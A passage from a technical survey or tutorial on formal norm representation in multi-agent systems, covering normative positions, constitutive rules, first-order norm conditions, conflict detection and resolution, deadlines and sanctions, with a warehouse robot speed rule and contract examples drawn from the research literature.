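| T₂ | yes | yes | no | those that change d from true to false |
| T₃ | yes | no | yes | those that leave d unchanged |
| T₄ | no | yes | yes | those that change d from false to true |
| T₅ | yes | no | no | those after which d is false |
| T₆ | no | yes | no | those that change d |
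| T₇ | no | no | yes | those after which d is true |

The speed norm becomes ⟨aisle ∧ person, T₅ slow⟩. This formula omits a marker for whose turn it is to act. The norm now applies to the robot's next act rather than to the current state. When a person steps in front of a fast robot, the robot has not yet violated the norm, but the norm prohibits any act that leaves it fast.

The positions also distinguish two meanings of "must not". The position T₅ slow is equivalent to T₇ ¬slow, just as an obligation is equivalent to a prohibition with the opposite content. But a norm that only forbids the robot to *make* itself fast is weaker. It is consistent with T₂, T₅ and T₆ for the condition slow, and the only act that all three prohibit is speeding up from slow, so a robot that is already fast could stay fast.

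Odelstad and Boman use the example of a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected zone of nine squares, and the norms limit how much two zones may overlap. Under one norm, a robot "shall" move so that an overlap of four squares does not become three. Under another, it "may never" produce an overlap of nine. Both norms become T₇, despite their different wording.

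Permissions are more awkward to translate. Under another norm, when two zones do not overlap, a robot may move so that they still do not overlap. Four positions (T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₅) include permission to make this true, so the consequence is "T₁ or T₂ or T₃ or T₅". This consequence prohibits an act only if all four positions prohibit it, and T₁ prohibits nothing. The permission alone therefore rules out no act, as in the three-part tuple.

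### Rules that create institutional facts

None of these positions can express a constitutive norm, such as a rule that raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid. The rule determines what raising a hand means, but it does not oblige, forbid or permit anyone to raise one, and nobody can violate it. Other norms can then refer to bids, for example by obliging the highest bidder to pay.

Singh's powers come close, since he treats a power as a case of one act counting as another. For example, the owner of an instrument can contribute it to a shared pool by saying so. But some institutional facts arise without anyone exercising a power, and whether or not anyone wants them to. Criado Pacheco's *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of Spanish traffic law, under which driving above 50 km/h in a town counts as a driving offence.

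Criado Pacheco therefore uses two kinds of tuple. Obligations, prohibitions and permissions have a slot for the modality, while constitutive norms have the form ⟨I, A, E, BF, IF⟩. I is the institution, A and E are the conditions that start and end the norm's validity, BF is a "brute" fact about the physical world, and IF is the institutional fact that it creates. The auction rule becomes

⟨auction house, bidding open, ¬bidding open, hand raised, bid made⟩.

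Constitutive norms can also define the atoms that appear in ordinary norms. If the warehouse operator rules that crossing a yellow line counts as being in the aisle, moving the line changes where the robot has to slow down without changing the speed norm.

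## Conditions written as logic formulas over environment states

In a norm tuple ⟨M, γ, ν⟩, each of the two conditions must specify a set of states, and a formula can do this without listing them. The context condition of the operator's speed norm, aisle ∧ person, covers four states. If the operator adds sixteen atoms for doors, batteries and so on, the same formula covers 2¹⁸ = 262,144 states.

### Formulas as sets of states

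Every formula φ corresponds to the set of states that satisfy it, and the connectives correspond to set operations. The formula φ ∧ ψ corresponds to the intersection of the sets for φ and ψ, φ ∨ ψ to their union, and ¬φ to the complement of the set for φ. A program can find the violations of an obligation by removing the set for ν from the set for γ. Different formulas can correspond to the same set, as aisle ∧ person and ¬(¬aisle ∨ ¬person) do.

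With finitely many atoms, every set of states has a formula. The designer can describe each state in the set with a conjunction, such as aisle ∧ person ∧ slow ∧ ¬carry, and join the conjunctions with ∨. As the designer adds atoms, the number of distinct conditions grows much faster than the number of states.

| Atoms | States | Distinct conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
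| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits |

Most conditions on twenty atoms can be expressed only by very long formulas, because there are far fewer short formulas than conditions. This seldom seems to matter in practice, since the conditions people put into norms usually depend on a handful of atoms.

### Variables and norm instances

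Propositional formulas cannot express "any robot" or "the same aisle". If the warehouse has ten robots, twenty workers and five aisles, the designer would need a separate atom for each robot or worker in each aisle, and 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 copies of the speed norm to cover every combination.

First-order formulas avoid this by using predicates and variables. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a literature survey, list both propositional and first-order norm languages, and observe that variables make norms general and compact. With in(X, A) for "X is in aisle A", a single tuple replaces the thousand copies:

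⟨O, robot(R) ∧ person(P) ∧ in(R, A) ∧ in(P, A), slow(R)⟩

By a common convention, variables start with a capital letter, and constants, which name particular things, start with a lowercase letter. The variable A is repeated, so the robot and the person must be in the same aisle.

A ground atom is one without variables, such as in(r1, a2). States are still sets of ground atoms, as in the planning model that Oren and Meneguzzi use. To test the general norm against a state, a program looks for a substitution, which is a list of variables with a replacement for each. Applying a substitution leaves constants as they are, replaces each listed variable, and leaves unlisted variables alone. Suppose the state is

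{robot(r1), robot(r2), person(ann), in(r1, a2), in(r2, a3), in(ann, a2), slow(r2)}.

The program can proceed as follows:

1. It matches robot(R) with robot(r1), so R becomes r1.
2. The atom in(R, A) is now in(r1, A), which matches in(r1, a2), so A becomes a2.
3. It matches person(P) with person(ann), so P becomes ann. The last atom of γ is now in(ann, a2), which is in the state, so γ holds.
4. It applies the same substitution, {R/r1, A/a2, P/ann}, to ν and obtains slow(r1).

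The resulting norm instance obliges robot r1 to be slow while it shares aisle a2 with Ann. Since slow(r1) is not in the state, r1 is violating the norm. If the program starts with r2 instead, it fails at the third step because nobody is in aisle a3.

Oren and colleagues create instances of contract clauses in this way. They require a substitution that replaces every variable in the activation condition, then apply it to the normative condition, the expiration condition and the target. How long the instance stays in force depends on the expiration condition, which the three-part tuple lacks.

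If Bob joins Ann in the aisle, the general norm produces a second instance, which also requires slow(r1). A monitor that fines robots for each violated instance would fine r1 twice for speeding once. This might be reasonable, since the robot is endangering two people, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

Some variables in ν might not appear in γ. For example, if ν is at(R, C), meaning "robot R is at charger C", and C does not appear in γ, the substitution gives C no value. Oren and colleagues count a normative condition as true if some choice of values for the remaining variables makes it true, so the robot can satisfy ν by being at any charger. If C meant "every charger", the robot would have to be at all of them at once, which is impossible.

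First-order conditions are also useful for learning norms, because one rule can cover many places. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent to move to a cell c if the cell contains apples and lies in foreign territory, written Apl(c) ∧ Foreign(c).

### Numerical constraints

Many rules involve quantities. The atom slow hides a decision about how fast is too fast, and a designer can make that decision explicit by adding constraints, which compare two terms using =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥. For example, the operator could forbid robots to exceed half a metre per second within two metres of a person:

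⟨F, distance(R, P, D) ∧ D < 2, speed(R, V) ∧ V > 0.5⟩

If the state contains distance(r1, ann, 1.4) and speed(r1, 0.8), the substitution gives D = 1.4 and V = 0.8. Both constraints hold, so r1 violates the norm. When distances can take any value, there are infinitely many states, so nobody could list the ones in which the norm applies.

In *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues use constraints for both the quality of goods and the seller's delivery deadline. The parties might move the deadline, so the language lets the program change constraints while the system is running.

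Some systems restrict how constraints can combine. In *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues allow ∧ between constraints but not ∨. To permit an agent to move to a position X with X < 10 or X = 15, the designer has to write two permissions. Splitting a permission this way is harmless, but splitting an obligation to move to *some* such position would oblige the agent to make two moves. Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover norms about "some" value.

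### Facts missing from the record

The states above list only the atoms that are true. The program infers that Ann is not in aisle a3 because in(ann, a3) is missing. The closed-world assumption is that missing facts are false, and negation as failure is the rule that infers ¬p when the program fails to find p.

García-Camino and colleagues make this assumption because the software in their institutions manages every interaction it regulates. If a bid is not in the record, it is reasonable to conclude that nobody made one. Aldewereld and colleagues use negation as failure for exceptions because a norm might have none. The programmer then does not have to state that each possible exception is false.

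A warehouse monitor relies on sensors, so an atom may be missing because a sensor is broken. If the person detector fails, the monitor treats the aisle as empty and misses a robot speeding past Ann. In an obligation, a missing atom in γ can therefore hide a violation, while one in ν can make the monitor report a violation that did not occur, as when the speed sensor fails.

A designer can make these failures safer by choosing different atoms. For example, "clear" could be defined as true only when a working sensor confirms that the aisle is empty. The norm ⟨O, aisle ∧ ¬clear, slow⟩ then applies both when the sensor detects someone and when it fails. Robots will sometimes slow down in an empty aisle, but that is probably better than speeding past a person.

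Another approach is to have the monitor infer actions it did not observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes cases in which the monitor can identify the action an agent executed from cases in which it can establish only that the agent violated a norm. The paper describes actions by their preconditions and effects, using the example of robots that move between rooms. If a robot was in one room and is now in another, it must have moved, even if no camera recorded the move.

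### Actions in a language of states

Many norms concern what agents do, and a simple way to express this in a state formula is to record actions as atoms. Aldewereld and colleagues use the condition done(buyer, won(Item, Price)) in an auction norm that obliges a winning buyer to pay. To make the norm checkable, they replace this atom with a message from the auctioneer to the buyer, and the payment with a message from the buyer to the payee. Both messages contain Item and Price, so paying for a different item does not fulfil the obligation.

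Action atoms also record who brought about a state. The state {aisle, person} can arise because the robot drove towards a person or because the person stepped in front of the robot. If the state also contains done(r1, enter(a2)), the operator can forbid robots from entering an occupied aisle at speed without blaming them when someone else walks in.

The designer has to decide how long these action atoms remain in the state. Suppose a norm forbids done(r1, accelerate) when someone is in the aisle, and the program never deletes action atoms. If the robot accelerates in an empty aisle in the morning and Ann walks in after lunch, the monitor will report a violation. One remedy is to delete each action atom after a single step. Another is to record when each action happened. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) stores every action with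 its agent, role and time, and checks that the time falls within the period when the norm is active.

### Connecting abstract terms to observable facts

Formulas are precise only if the program can tell when their atoms are true. Aldewereld and colleagues consider an auction house that obliges participants to identify themselves when they enter. Nothing in the auction software corresponds directly to "identify", so the house adds a counts-as rule:

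[participant gives certificate to manager AND manager checks certificate] counts as participant identifies

This is a constitutive norm, like the earlier rule that raising a hand makes a bid. It lets the program replace an abstract atom with a formula about recorded actions. Another auction house could keep the same obligation but accept a password instead.

The choice of rule can change who is able to comply. Under the rule above, a participant who hands over a certificate has not identified themselves until the manager checks it. If the manager forgets, the participant violates the norm through no fault of their own. The house could avoid this by counting the handover alone as identification and separately obliging the manager to check the certificate.

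Counts-as rules do not always make a norm practical to enforce. Aldewereld and colleagues warn that terms in human laws are often too vague to connect to a single test. In other cases the violation is easy to detect but hard to repair, as when a winning bidder disconnects without paying. They solve this by obliging everyone to pay a deposit on entry, which the auction house can use if the winner disappears.

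### Detecting conflicts

Once γ and ν are formulas, a program can look for conflicts before any agent acts. Let κ stand for what a norm requires, which is ν for an obligation and ¬ν for a prohibition. A formula is satisfiable if at least one state satisfies it. Two norms conflict throughout their overlap when

- γ₁ ∧ γ₂ is satisfiable, so there are states in which both norms apply
- γ₁ ∧ γ₂ ∧ κ₁ ∧ κ₂ is not satisfiable, so none of those states complies with both

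For example, the earlier rule that a loaded robot must never be slow becomes ⟨F, aisle ∧ carry, slow⟩ if it covers only the aisle. This norm and the speed norm both apply when aisle ∧ person ∧ carry is true. That formula holds in two states, because only slow can still vary.

| State | ⟨O, aisle ∧ person, slow⟩ | ⟨F, aisle ∧ carry, slow⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| {aisle, person, carry} | violated | complied with |
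| {aisle, person, carry, slow} | complied with | violated |

Complying with both would require slow ∧ ¬slow, so the norms conflict.

This test can miss conflicts that depend on something the agent cannot change. Suppose the second norm is instead ⟨F, aisle, slow ∧ carry⟩, which forbids robots from being slow while loaded. The state {aisle, person, slow} complies with both norms, so the test finds no conflict. But a robot that meets Ann while carrying a load it cannot put down will violate one of the norms. To find such cases, the designer has to specify which atoms the robot controls and repeat the test for each combination of truth values of the other atoms.

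Comparing norms in pairs can also miss conflicts. For example, one norm may require a robot to be slow or loaded in the aisle, while a second bans being slow there and a third bans being loaded there. The robot can comply with any two of these norms but not with all three. Santos and colleagues report that every detection method they review compares only two norms at a time. The formulas do not impose this limit, since a program can join the conditions of any number of norms with ∧. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) tests whole sets of rules for situations in which every possible continuation breaks at least one rule.

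Permissions need separate treatment because no state violates them. If one norm permits an action and another forbids it, an agent can comply with both by not acting. Santos and colleagues explain that, for this reason, some researchers call such a pair an inconsistency rather than a conflict, and that a permission can indicate only a possible conflict. Kollingbaum and colleagues do treat the pair as a conflict, which is reasonable for finding mistakes in a rulebook, because an agent that reads both norms will not know whether it may act.

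### Resolving conflicts by narrowing a norm

The method of Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and their colleagues detects conflicts between norms with variables and then removes the overlap. Their norms regulate actions and have no separate γ, so constraints on the variables determine which actions each norm covers. In one example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, an agent has to place sensor s1 at a position (X, Y) on a grid. An obligation and a prohibition cover different rectangles:

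- obligation: deploy(s1, X₁, Y₁), with 10 ≤ X₁ ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y₁ ≤ 45
- prohibition: deploy(s1, X₂, Y₂), with 5 ≤ X₂ ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y₂ ≤ 40

The program begins with unification, which means finding a substitution that makes two expressions identical. Here it replaces X₁ with X₂ and Y₁ with Y₂, and matches the agents and roles. If one norm had concerned a different sensor, unification would have failed and there would have been no direct conflict.

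Next, a constraint solver combines the limits and finds that they overlap where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. (Vasconcelos and colleagues print 60 as the upper limit for X, but the obligation's upper limit is 50.) The program also checks that the norms are active at overlapping times.

To resolve the conflict in favour of the obligation, the program narrows the prohibition. It takes the obligation's four limits and adds the opposite of each to a separate copy of the prohibition. The copies with Y < 5 and Y > 45 are useless, because the prohibition covers only values of Y from 15 to 40. The other two replace the original:

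- deploy(s1, X, Y), with 5 ≤ X < 10 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40
- deploy(s1, X, Y), with 50 < X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40

If the coordinates are whole numbers, the original prohibition covers 56 × 26 = 1,456 positions, and the two new ones together cover 390. This may narrow the prohibition far more than necessary. The obligation covers 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions, of which the original prohibition rules out 1,066. An agent that has to place the sensor at only one position could choose any of the remaining 615, such as (20, 10), and comply with both norms. The norms really conflict only if the obligation requires a sensor at every position. Vasconcelos and colleagues adopt the "every" reading to keep the method simple, but note that obligations normally concern "some" value.

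The method works better when one norm is an exception to another. Kollingbaum and colleagues consider a research contract that forbids the lead researcher from claiming any expenses, but permits claims for staff costs and travel. Their program narrows the ban to claims for any expense X where X ≠ staff costs and X ≠ travel. The permissions remain in the contract, and the ban no longer contradicts them.

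When two norms conflict, someone still has to decide which one to narrow. In the warehouse, the operator could exempt loaded robots from the speed norm, giving ⟨O, aisle ∧ person ∧ ¬carry, slow⟩, or exempt occupied aisles from the ban, giving ⟨F, aisle ∧ carry ∧ ¬person, slow⟩. Both changes remove the conflict, but the first lets loaded robots drive fast past people.

Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore let the designer supply policies for choosing between conflicting norms. A policy can follow the traditional legal principles of favouring the more recent norm or the one from the higher authority. A third legal principle favours the more specific norm. A program can test whether γ₁ is more specific than γ₂ by checking that every state satisfying γ₁ also satisfies γ₂, but not the reverse. This principle doesn't settle the warehouse conflict, since some occupied aisles contain no loaded robot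 and some loaded robots meet nobody.

More recent work still combines such principles. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) deals with a continuous stream of norms. In its example, your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook and has just asked you to help with the vegetables. The second request is more recent and more specific, so either principle would favour it. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) aims to accommodate different policies and to resolve conflicts before deployment, so that the agent need not use resources on them while it runs.

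A norm should also regain its original scope when the reason for narrowing it disappears. If the operator withdraws the ban on slow loaded robots, any exemption the ban created in the speed norm should be removed too. Vasconcelos and colleagues handle this by keeping a history of the norm set. To remove a norm, their program restores the set from before that norm was added, then adds the later norms again.

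### Direct and indirect conflicts

A direct conflict is visible from the norms alone, such as when one norm obliges an agent to do p and another forbids it. An indirect conflict also depends on facts about the domain. Santos and colleagues give the example of an obligation to do q and a ban on p, where doing q implies doing p.

The program can add these facts to both parts of the conflict test as a formula D. Suppose one norm obliges a robot to carry a load in the aisle and another forbids it to be slow there. The state {aisle, carry} complies with both. But if the motor is so weak that a loaded robot is always slow, D is carry → slow, which rules that state out. No other state in the overlap complies with both norms, so they conflict indirectly.

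The research contract contains a similar hidden conflict. A commercial service offers to analyse the researcher's data for a fee. The obligation to pay the fee does not mention claims, so comparing it directly with the ban on other claims reveals no conflict. Kollingbaum and colleagues add a rule that paying for something amounts to claiming it, which makes the conflict detectable.

da Silva, Braga and Zahn, in *Indirect Normative Conflict*, identify four relationships between actions that can cause such conflicts.

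| Relationship | Example | Conflicting norms |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | flying is a way of moving | a ban on moving; an obligation or permission to fly |
| Composition | governing a system includes applying sanctions | an obligation or permission to govern; a ban on applying sanctions |
| Orthogonality | a plane cannot fly and taxi at once | an obligation to fly; an obligation or permission to taxi at the same time |
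| Dependency | applying sanctions requires finding violations first | a ban on finding violations; an obligation or permission to apply sanctions |

When one action is a kind of another, as flying is a kind of moving, whether two norms conflict depends on which action is banned and which is required. A ban on moving conflicts with an obligation to fly, but a ban on flying does not conflict with an obligation to move if the plane can still taxi. The obligation to move leads to a conflict only if other norms ban every way of moving.

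Vasconcelos and colleagues are less careful about direction. In their rescue scenario, evacuating people consists of gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter and lifting the people out, and their program applies any norm about evacuation to all three actions. This makes sense for an obligation, but it also turns a ban on evacuation into a ban on gathering intelligence, which is harmless on its own. Da Silva and colleagues avoid this by reporting a conflict with a ban on a whole action only if other norms oblige or permit all its parts.

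A conflict can also be hard to see when two norms refer to different but related people and places. da Silva and colleagues give the example of one norm that obliges attendees to be silent during talks and another that allows students to ask questions in class. The norms seem unrelated until the program is told that students are attendees, classes are talks, and nobody can ask a question while staying silent. The program first applies the general norms to the more specific people and places, then compares the actions. This is again only a possible conflict, since a student can comply with both norms by staying silent, but whoever wrote the rules probably didn't intend it.

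Finding an indirect conflict can be more useful than resolving it automatically. In the rescue scenario, a commander must evacuate stranded workers, but a safety rule forbids flying helicopters in bad weather. The program can narrow the ban so that the commander may fly to the workers' location, but the weather would still be bad. The commander could instead ask a partner team for help, but that requires sharing intelligence, which another norm forbids. Vasconcelos and colleagues present the program as a way to show the commander these options.

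### The cost of checking

Evaluating a propositional formula in a known state takes time proportional to the formula's length, because the program looks up each atom once and works through the connectives. A monitor can check thousands of short norms after every step.

Evaluation takes more computation when a norm has variables, because the program has to search for substitutions. A norm with k variables, each with m possible values, has up to mᵏ substitutions. The warehouse's robots, workers and aisles form 1,000 combinations, but the program does not have to try them all. Once it has chosen a robot and found its aisle, it has to consider only the workers in that aisle.

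Testing whether two conditions overlap is harder, because no state is given and the program has to find one where both hold. Deciding whether a propositional formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With fifty atoms, trying every state would mean checking about 10¹⁵ states. Modern solvers are usually much faster on formulas that arise in practice. The test is easy when both conditions are conjunctions of atoms and negated atoms, like most of those in the warehouse. Two such conditions overlap unless one contains an atom and the other contains its negation.

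Richer languages can make conflicts slower to detect. Unification takes time proportional to the size of the expressions, but Santos and colleagues report that one system translates the search for conflicts into a consistency check on an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a domain. In the language that system uses, the check is NEXPTIME-complete, and such problems are considered much harder than NP-complete ones.

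Resolving conflicts by narrowing norms can take a lot of computation even when each comparison takes little. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculate that a new norm can split into as many as cⁿ narrower norms if it conflicts with n old norms that have c constraints each and is always the one narrowed. With four constraints and ten old norms, that is 1,048,576. If the old norms are narrowed instead, and the new norm has four constraints, they split into at most 10 × 4 = 40. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely, since a new norm will rarely conflict with every existing one.

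## Longer tuples: activation, deadlines, addressees and sanctions

The three-part tuple ⟨M, γ, ν⟩ identifies the states that break a norm, but it does not specify how long the norm lasts once it is triggered. Suppose the robot drives into the aisle at normal speed while a person is there, brakes, speeds up when the person leaves, and drives out. The table shows the five states of this trip and three ways to judge them. In the last two columns, the speed norm starts when the robot shares the aisle with someone and ends when the robot leaves.

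| | State | Judged state by state | Robot must stay slow | Robot must be slow at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | { } | does not apply | not in force | not in force |
| t1 | {aisle, person} | violation | violation | not yet done |
| t2 | {aisle, person, slow} | compliance | compliance | done |
| t3 | {aisle} | does not apply | violation | done |
| t4 | { } | does not apply | ended | ended |

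The robot violates the norm once, twice or never depending on the column, although M, γ and ν are the same in all three. An operator might prefer the stricter reading in the fourth column because someone who has just left the aisle could step back in. The reading in the last column is a poor speed rule because the robot could pass a person at full speed and brake at the exit, but it would suit an instruction to recharge before the end of a shift.

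### Activation and expiry

Longer tuples replace γ with an activation condition and an expiry condition. The norm starts when the activation condition becomes true and can stay in force after that condition stops holding. It ends when the expiry condition becomes true. In the last two columns of the table, the activation condition is aisle ∧ person and the expiry condition is ¬aisle.

Some norms do not need a longer tuple. The 2009 version of the contract paper by Oren and colleagues gives the example of a norm that Alice should keep a door closed whenever it is windy. The norm is in force exactly while the wind blows, so one context condition is enough. If the door blows open, Alice violates the norm until someone closes it, and she violates it again if the door reopens.

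Dates and actions can also start or end a norm. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, an action starts the norm, and the deadline is a number of time units counted from the end of that action, so each instance of the norm has its own deadline. If the robot must recharge within 30 minutes of finishing a delivery, deliveries that end at 9:00 and 9:20 create deadlines at 9:30 and 9:50.

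A deadline written as a formula over states cannot count time in this way. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that no norm of the kind they study can distinguish the trace (s₁, s₂, s₃) from (s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃). Suppose s₁ is {aisle, person}, s₂ is {aisle, person, slow} and s₃ is {aisle, slow}. The robot brakes after one step in the first trace and after two in the second, but the operator cannot allow one and forbid the other without adding an atom for a clock.

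### Maintenance and achievement

A maintenance obligation requires ν to hold in every state while the norm is in force. An achievement obligation requires ν to hold in at least one state before a deadline. The 2021 paper by Dell'Anna and colleagues gives exact rules for a tuple with a condition, a prohibited or required formula, and a deadline:

- A trace violates a prohibition if the condition is true in some state, the prohibited formula is true in that state or a later one, and the deadline is not true in any state strictly between the two.
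- A trace violates an obligation if the condition is true in some state, the deadline is true in that state or a later one, and the required formula is false in both states and in every state between them.

In this format, prohibitions work like maintenance obligations, and obligations are achievement obligations. If the condition is aisle ∧ person and the deadline is ¬aisle, the robot's trip violates a prohibition on ¬slow but satisfies an obligation to be slow.

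As a side effect of the words "strictly between", the prohibition still covers the state in which the deadline arrives. A robot that stays slow throughout the aisle but is fast in its first state outside would violate the prohibition. The operator can avoid this by prohibiting aisle ∧ ¬slow instead of ¬slow.

Whether revising a deadline relaxes a norm also depends on the difference between maintenance and achievement. In their 2018 paper on norm revision, Dell'Anna and colleagues classify making a deadline true in more situations as a relaxation, because the norm can end sooner. This is correct for prohibitions and maintenance obligations. One of their examples requires cars to stay below 50 km/h until they are off the road, and ending that obligation earlier gives drivers more freedom. But the same change makes an achievement obligation stricter. If the robot must recharge before noon, changing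 the deadline to "noon or the next delivery, whichever is first" gives it less time.

An achievement obligation without a deadline is hard to violate, since the agent can always put the task off. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, report the view that deadlines are essential for such obligations, and propose a formal account that measures deadlines in real time. A maintenance obligation doesn't need a deadline, because a single state is enough to violate it.

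An agent might also do what is required at the moment the deadline arrives. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *A Context-based Institutional Normative Environment*, count this as fulfilment but show that a program can easily get it wrong. Suppose one rule records a fulfilment when the required fact has occurred and no violation is on record, and another records a violation when the deadline has passed and no fulfilment is on record. If the fact and the deadline arrive together, the result depends on which rule runs first. They solve this by making the second rule check whether the fact itself is missing.

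It also matters whether the obligation survives a missed deadline. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira contrast a fine, which the offender still owes after the due date, with a conference paper, which is pointless to submit late. In their model, obligations end at the deadline, so an agent that has violated one can no longer fulfil it. To represent a fine, the program has to create the obligation again after each violation.

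### How Oren and colleagues track a norm

The contract format of Oren and colleagues makes the opposite choice. An obligation stays in force until its expiry condition is true, however often the agent violates it in the meantime. A program updates the norm instances in every new state:

1. It takes the instances from the previous state, removes any that expired there, and adds an instance for each substitution that makes an activation condition true.
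2. It sorts the instances by whether their normative condition is now true or false, and separately lists those whose expiration condition is true.
3. It marks an obligation as violated if its normative condition is false. If an instance expires in this state, the program marks it as fulfilled if it is not violated, and as unfulfilled if it is.

With the parts in the order type, activation condition, normative condition, expiration condition and target, the operator's norm could be

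⟨obligation, aisle ∧ person, slow, ¬aisle, robot⟩.

On the robot's trip, the program creates an instance at t1 and marks it as violated. The violation ends at t2. At t3 the activation condition is false, but the instance is still in force and the robot is fast, so the program marks a second violation.

At t4 the robot has left the aisle, so the instance expires, but the program only removes it in the next state. Since the robot is fast at t4, the program marks a third violation and the instance ends as unfulfilled. Changing the normative condition to slow ∨ ¬aisle removes the third violation. The instance then ends as fulfilled, even though the robot violated it twice, because that label depends only on the last state. An operator who wants to know how the robot behaved throughout the trip also has to record the earlier states.

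These results depend on correcting a slip in the paper. Its formal definition also counts an instance's condition as false if it was false in the previous state. Under that definition, the robot would still be violating the norm at t2, just after braking. The surrounding text makes clear that the program should test the current state. The definition of a newly created instance also has a slip, which would make the program treat every continuing instance as new. The 2009 version has the same two definitions.

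*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* uses a language, NPL(s), that gives each obligation an agent, a goal, a deadline and a "maintenance condition". The obligation stays active only while this condition is true, but the agent is not required to keep it true. If the condition becomes false, the obligation becomes inactive, which is a third outcome besides fulfilled and unfulfilled. For example, an obligation to fetch a box could lapse when the customer cancels the order.

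### The car-repair contract

Oren and colleagues illustrate their format with a five-state example about a contract between a garage called Bob Repairs and an insurance broker. One clause obliges the garage to repair a car within seven days of the contract's start, provided the car is at the repair shop. The other obliges it to pay a fine if it violates the first.

| State | Event | Repair clause | Fine clause |
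|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the car is at the shop | comes into force | not in force |
| 2 | the seven days are still running | in force | not in force |
| 3 | the seven days have passed | violated | comes into force |
| 4 | the garage pays the fine | still violated | fulfilled |
| 5 | the garage repairs the car | fulfilled | not in force |

The printed tuples do not produce this story. In the 2008 paper, the normative condition of the repair clause is only that the car is at the shop, and the clause expires if the repair is on time *or* done. "On time" is true from the first day, so the clause would expire immediately. The 2009 version changes the normative condition to "on time and at the shop", and the clause expires when the garage has repaired the car. Under this version, the garage violates the clause after seven days, as intended. But a late repair cannot make "on time" true again, so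 the clause ends unfulfilled. The garage would also violate the clause if the owner took the car away on the second day.

The story works if the normative condition is the formula that the 2008 paper puts in the expiration slot:

⟨obligation, atRepairShop(Car), onTime(T) ∨ done(repairCar(Car)), done(repairCar(Car)), BobRepairs⟩

The condition is true for the first seven days because of onTime, false while the repair is late, and true again once the garage has done the work. In a format that tests ν in every state, a designer can express achievement obligations with a condition of the form "there is still time, or it is done".

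The fine clause lacks such a grace period. Its normative condition is that the garage has paid, which is false when the clause comes into force in state 3. Under the definitions, the garage therefore violates the fine clause before it has a chance to pay. This has no consequences in the example, but a third clause that punished late payment would take effect immediately.

The expiration condition determines whether the garage still has to repair the car after the deadline. In the story it does, but Oren and colleagues note that the parties could instead let the repair clause expire after seven days, so that a late garage pays the fine and does no repair. They also see an advantage in lasting violations, because the parties can assess penalties over the whole delay. However, if the atom finePaid stays true after the first payment, any new instance of the fine clause, such as one for a second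 fine, expires as soon as it begins.

### Addressees

A norm without a slot for its addressee can result in a penalty for the wrong agent. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of two cars at opposite ends of a narrow road. The norm obliges car c1 to move and car c2 to wait, with a fine of €10,000 for c2. Their tuple has no addressee, so the sanction specifies which car pays. If c1 refuses to move, the required formula, move(c1) ∧ wait(c2), is false and c2 owes the fine even though it waited. The designer could fix this by writing a separate norm for each car.

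Oren and colleagues write the target as a formula, and the program determines which agents satisfy it. A contract can therefore impose a clause on a role, such as the repairer, before anyone knows which company will fill it. Roles can also inherit clauses. If every car repairer is a repairer, a company that fills the car repairer role must also follow the clauses for repairers. The target can even depend on another norm, as when a penalty applies to whoever violated an earlier clause.

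When a norm has several addressees, the designer has to decide how many must comply for it to count as fulfilled. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, suggest that in a small group everyone might have to comply, while in a large society a certain proportion may be enough. They avoid choosing a threshold by creating a separate norm instance for each addressee and judging each agent on its own. Their norms can also list beneficiaries, since an agent may consider whom a norm helps when deciding whether to follow it.

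### Exceptions

Suppose the warehouse has a fire alarm, and the operator does not want the speed norm to delay a robot that is clearing an escape route. If ε is the exception, here alarm, a state s violates the obligation exactly when

s ⊨ γ ∧ ¬ε ∧ ¬ν.

As with the exemption for loaded robots, the operator can write the exception into γ, which gives ⟨O, aisle ∧ person ∧ ¬alarm, slow⟩.

However, an exception can also mean that the agent violates the norm but nobody may punish it. López y López and colleagues describe exceptions in both ways. With the alarm, the warehouse has five atoms and 32 states. If the alarm suspends the norm, two of these states are violations. If it only protects the robot from punishment, four are violations and the operator may punish two of them. The second meaning is better if the operator wants to know how often robots speed past people during alarms, and the exception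 then belongs with the sanction rather than in γ.

### Sanctions

The simplest approach is to put the sanction in the tuple. Dell'Anna and colleagues use four parts, (condition; O or F of φ; deadline; sanction), where the sanction is an atom that becomes true when an agent violates the norm. This makes fines easy to compare. It also separates changes to what counts as a violation, such as raising a speed limit, from changes to the penalty, such as lowering the fine.

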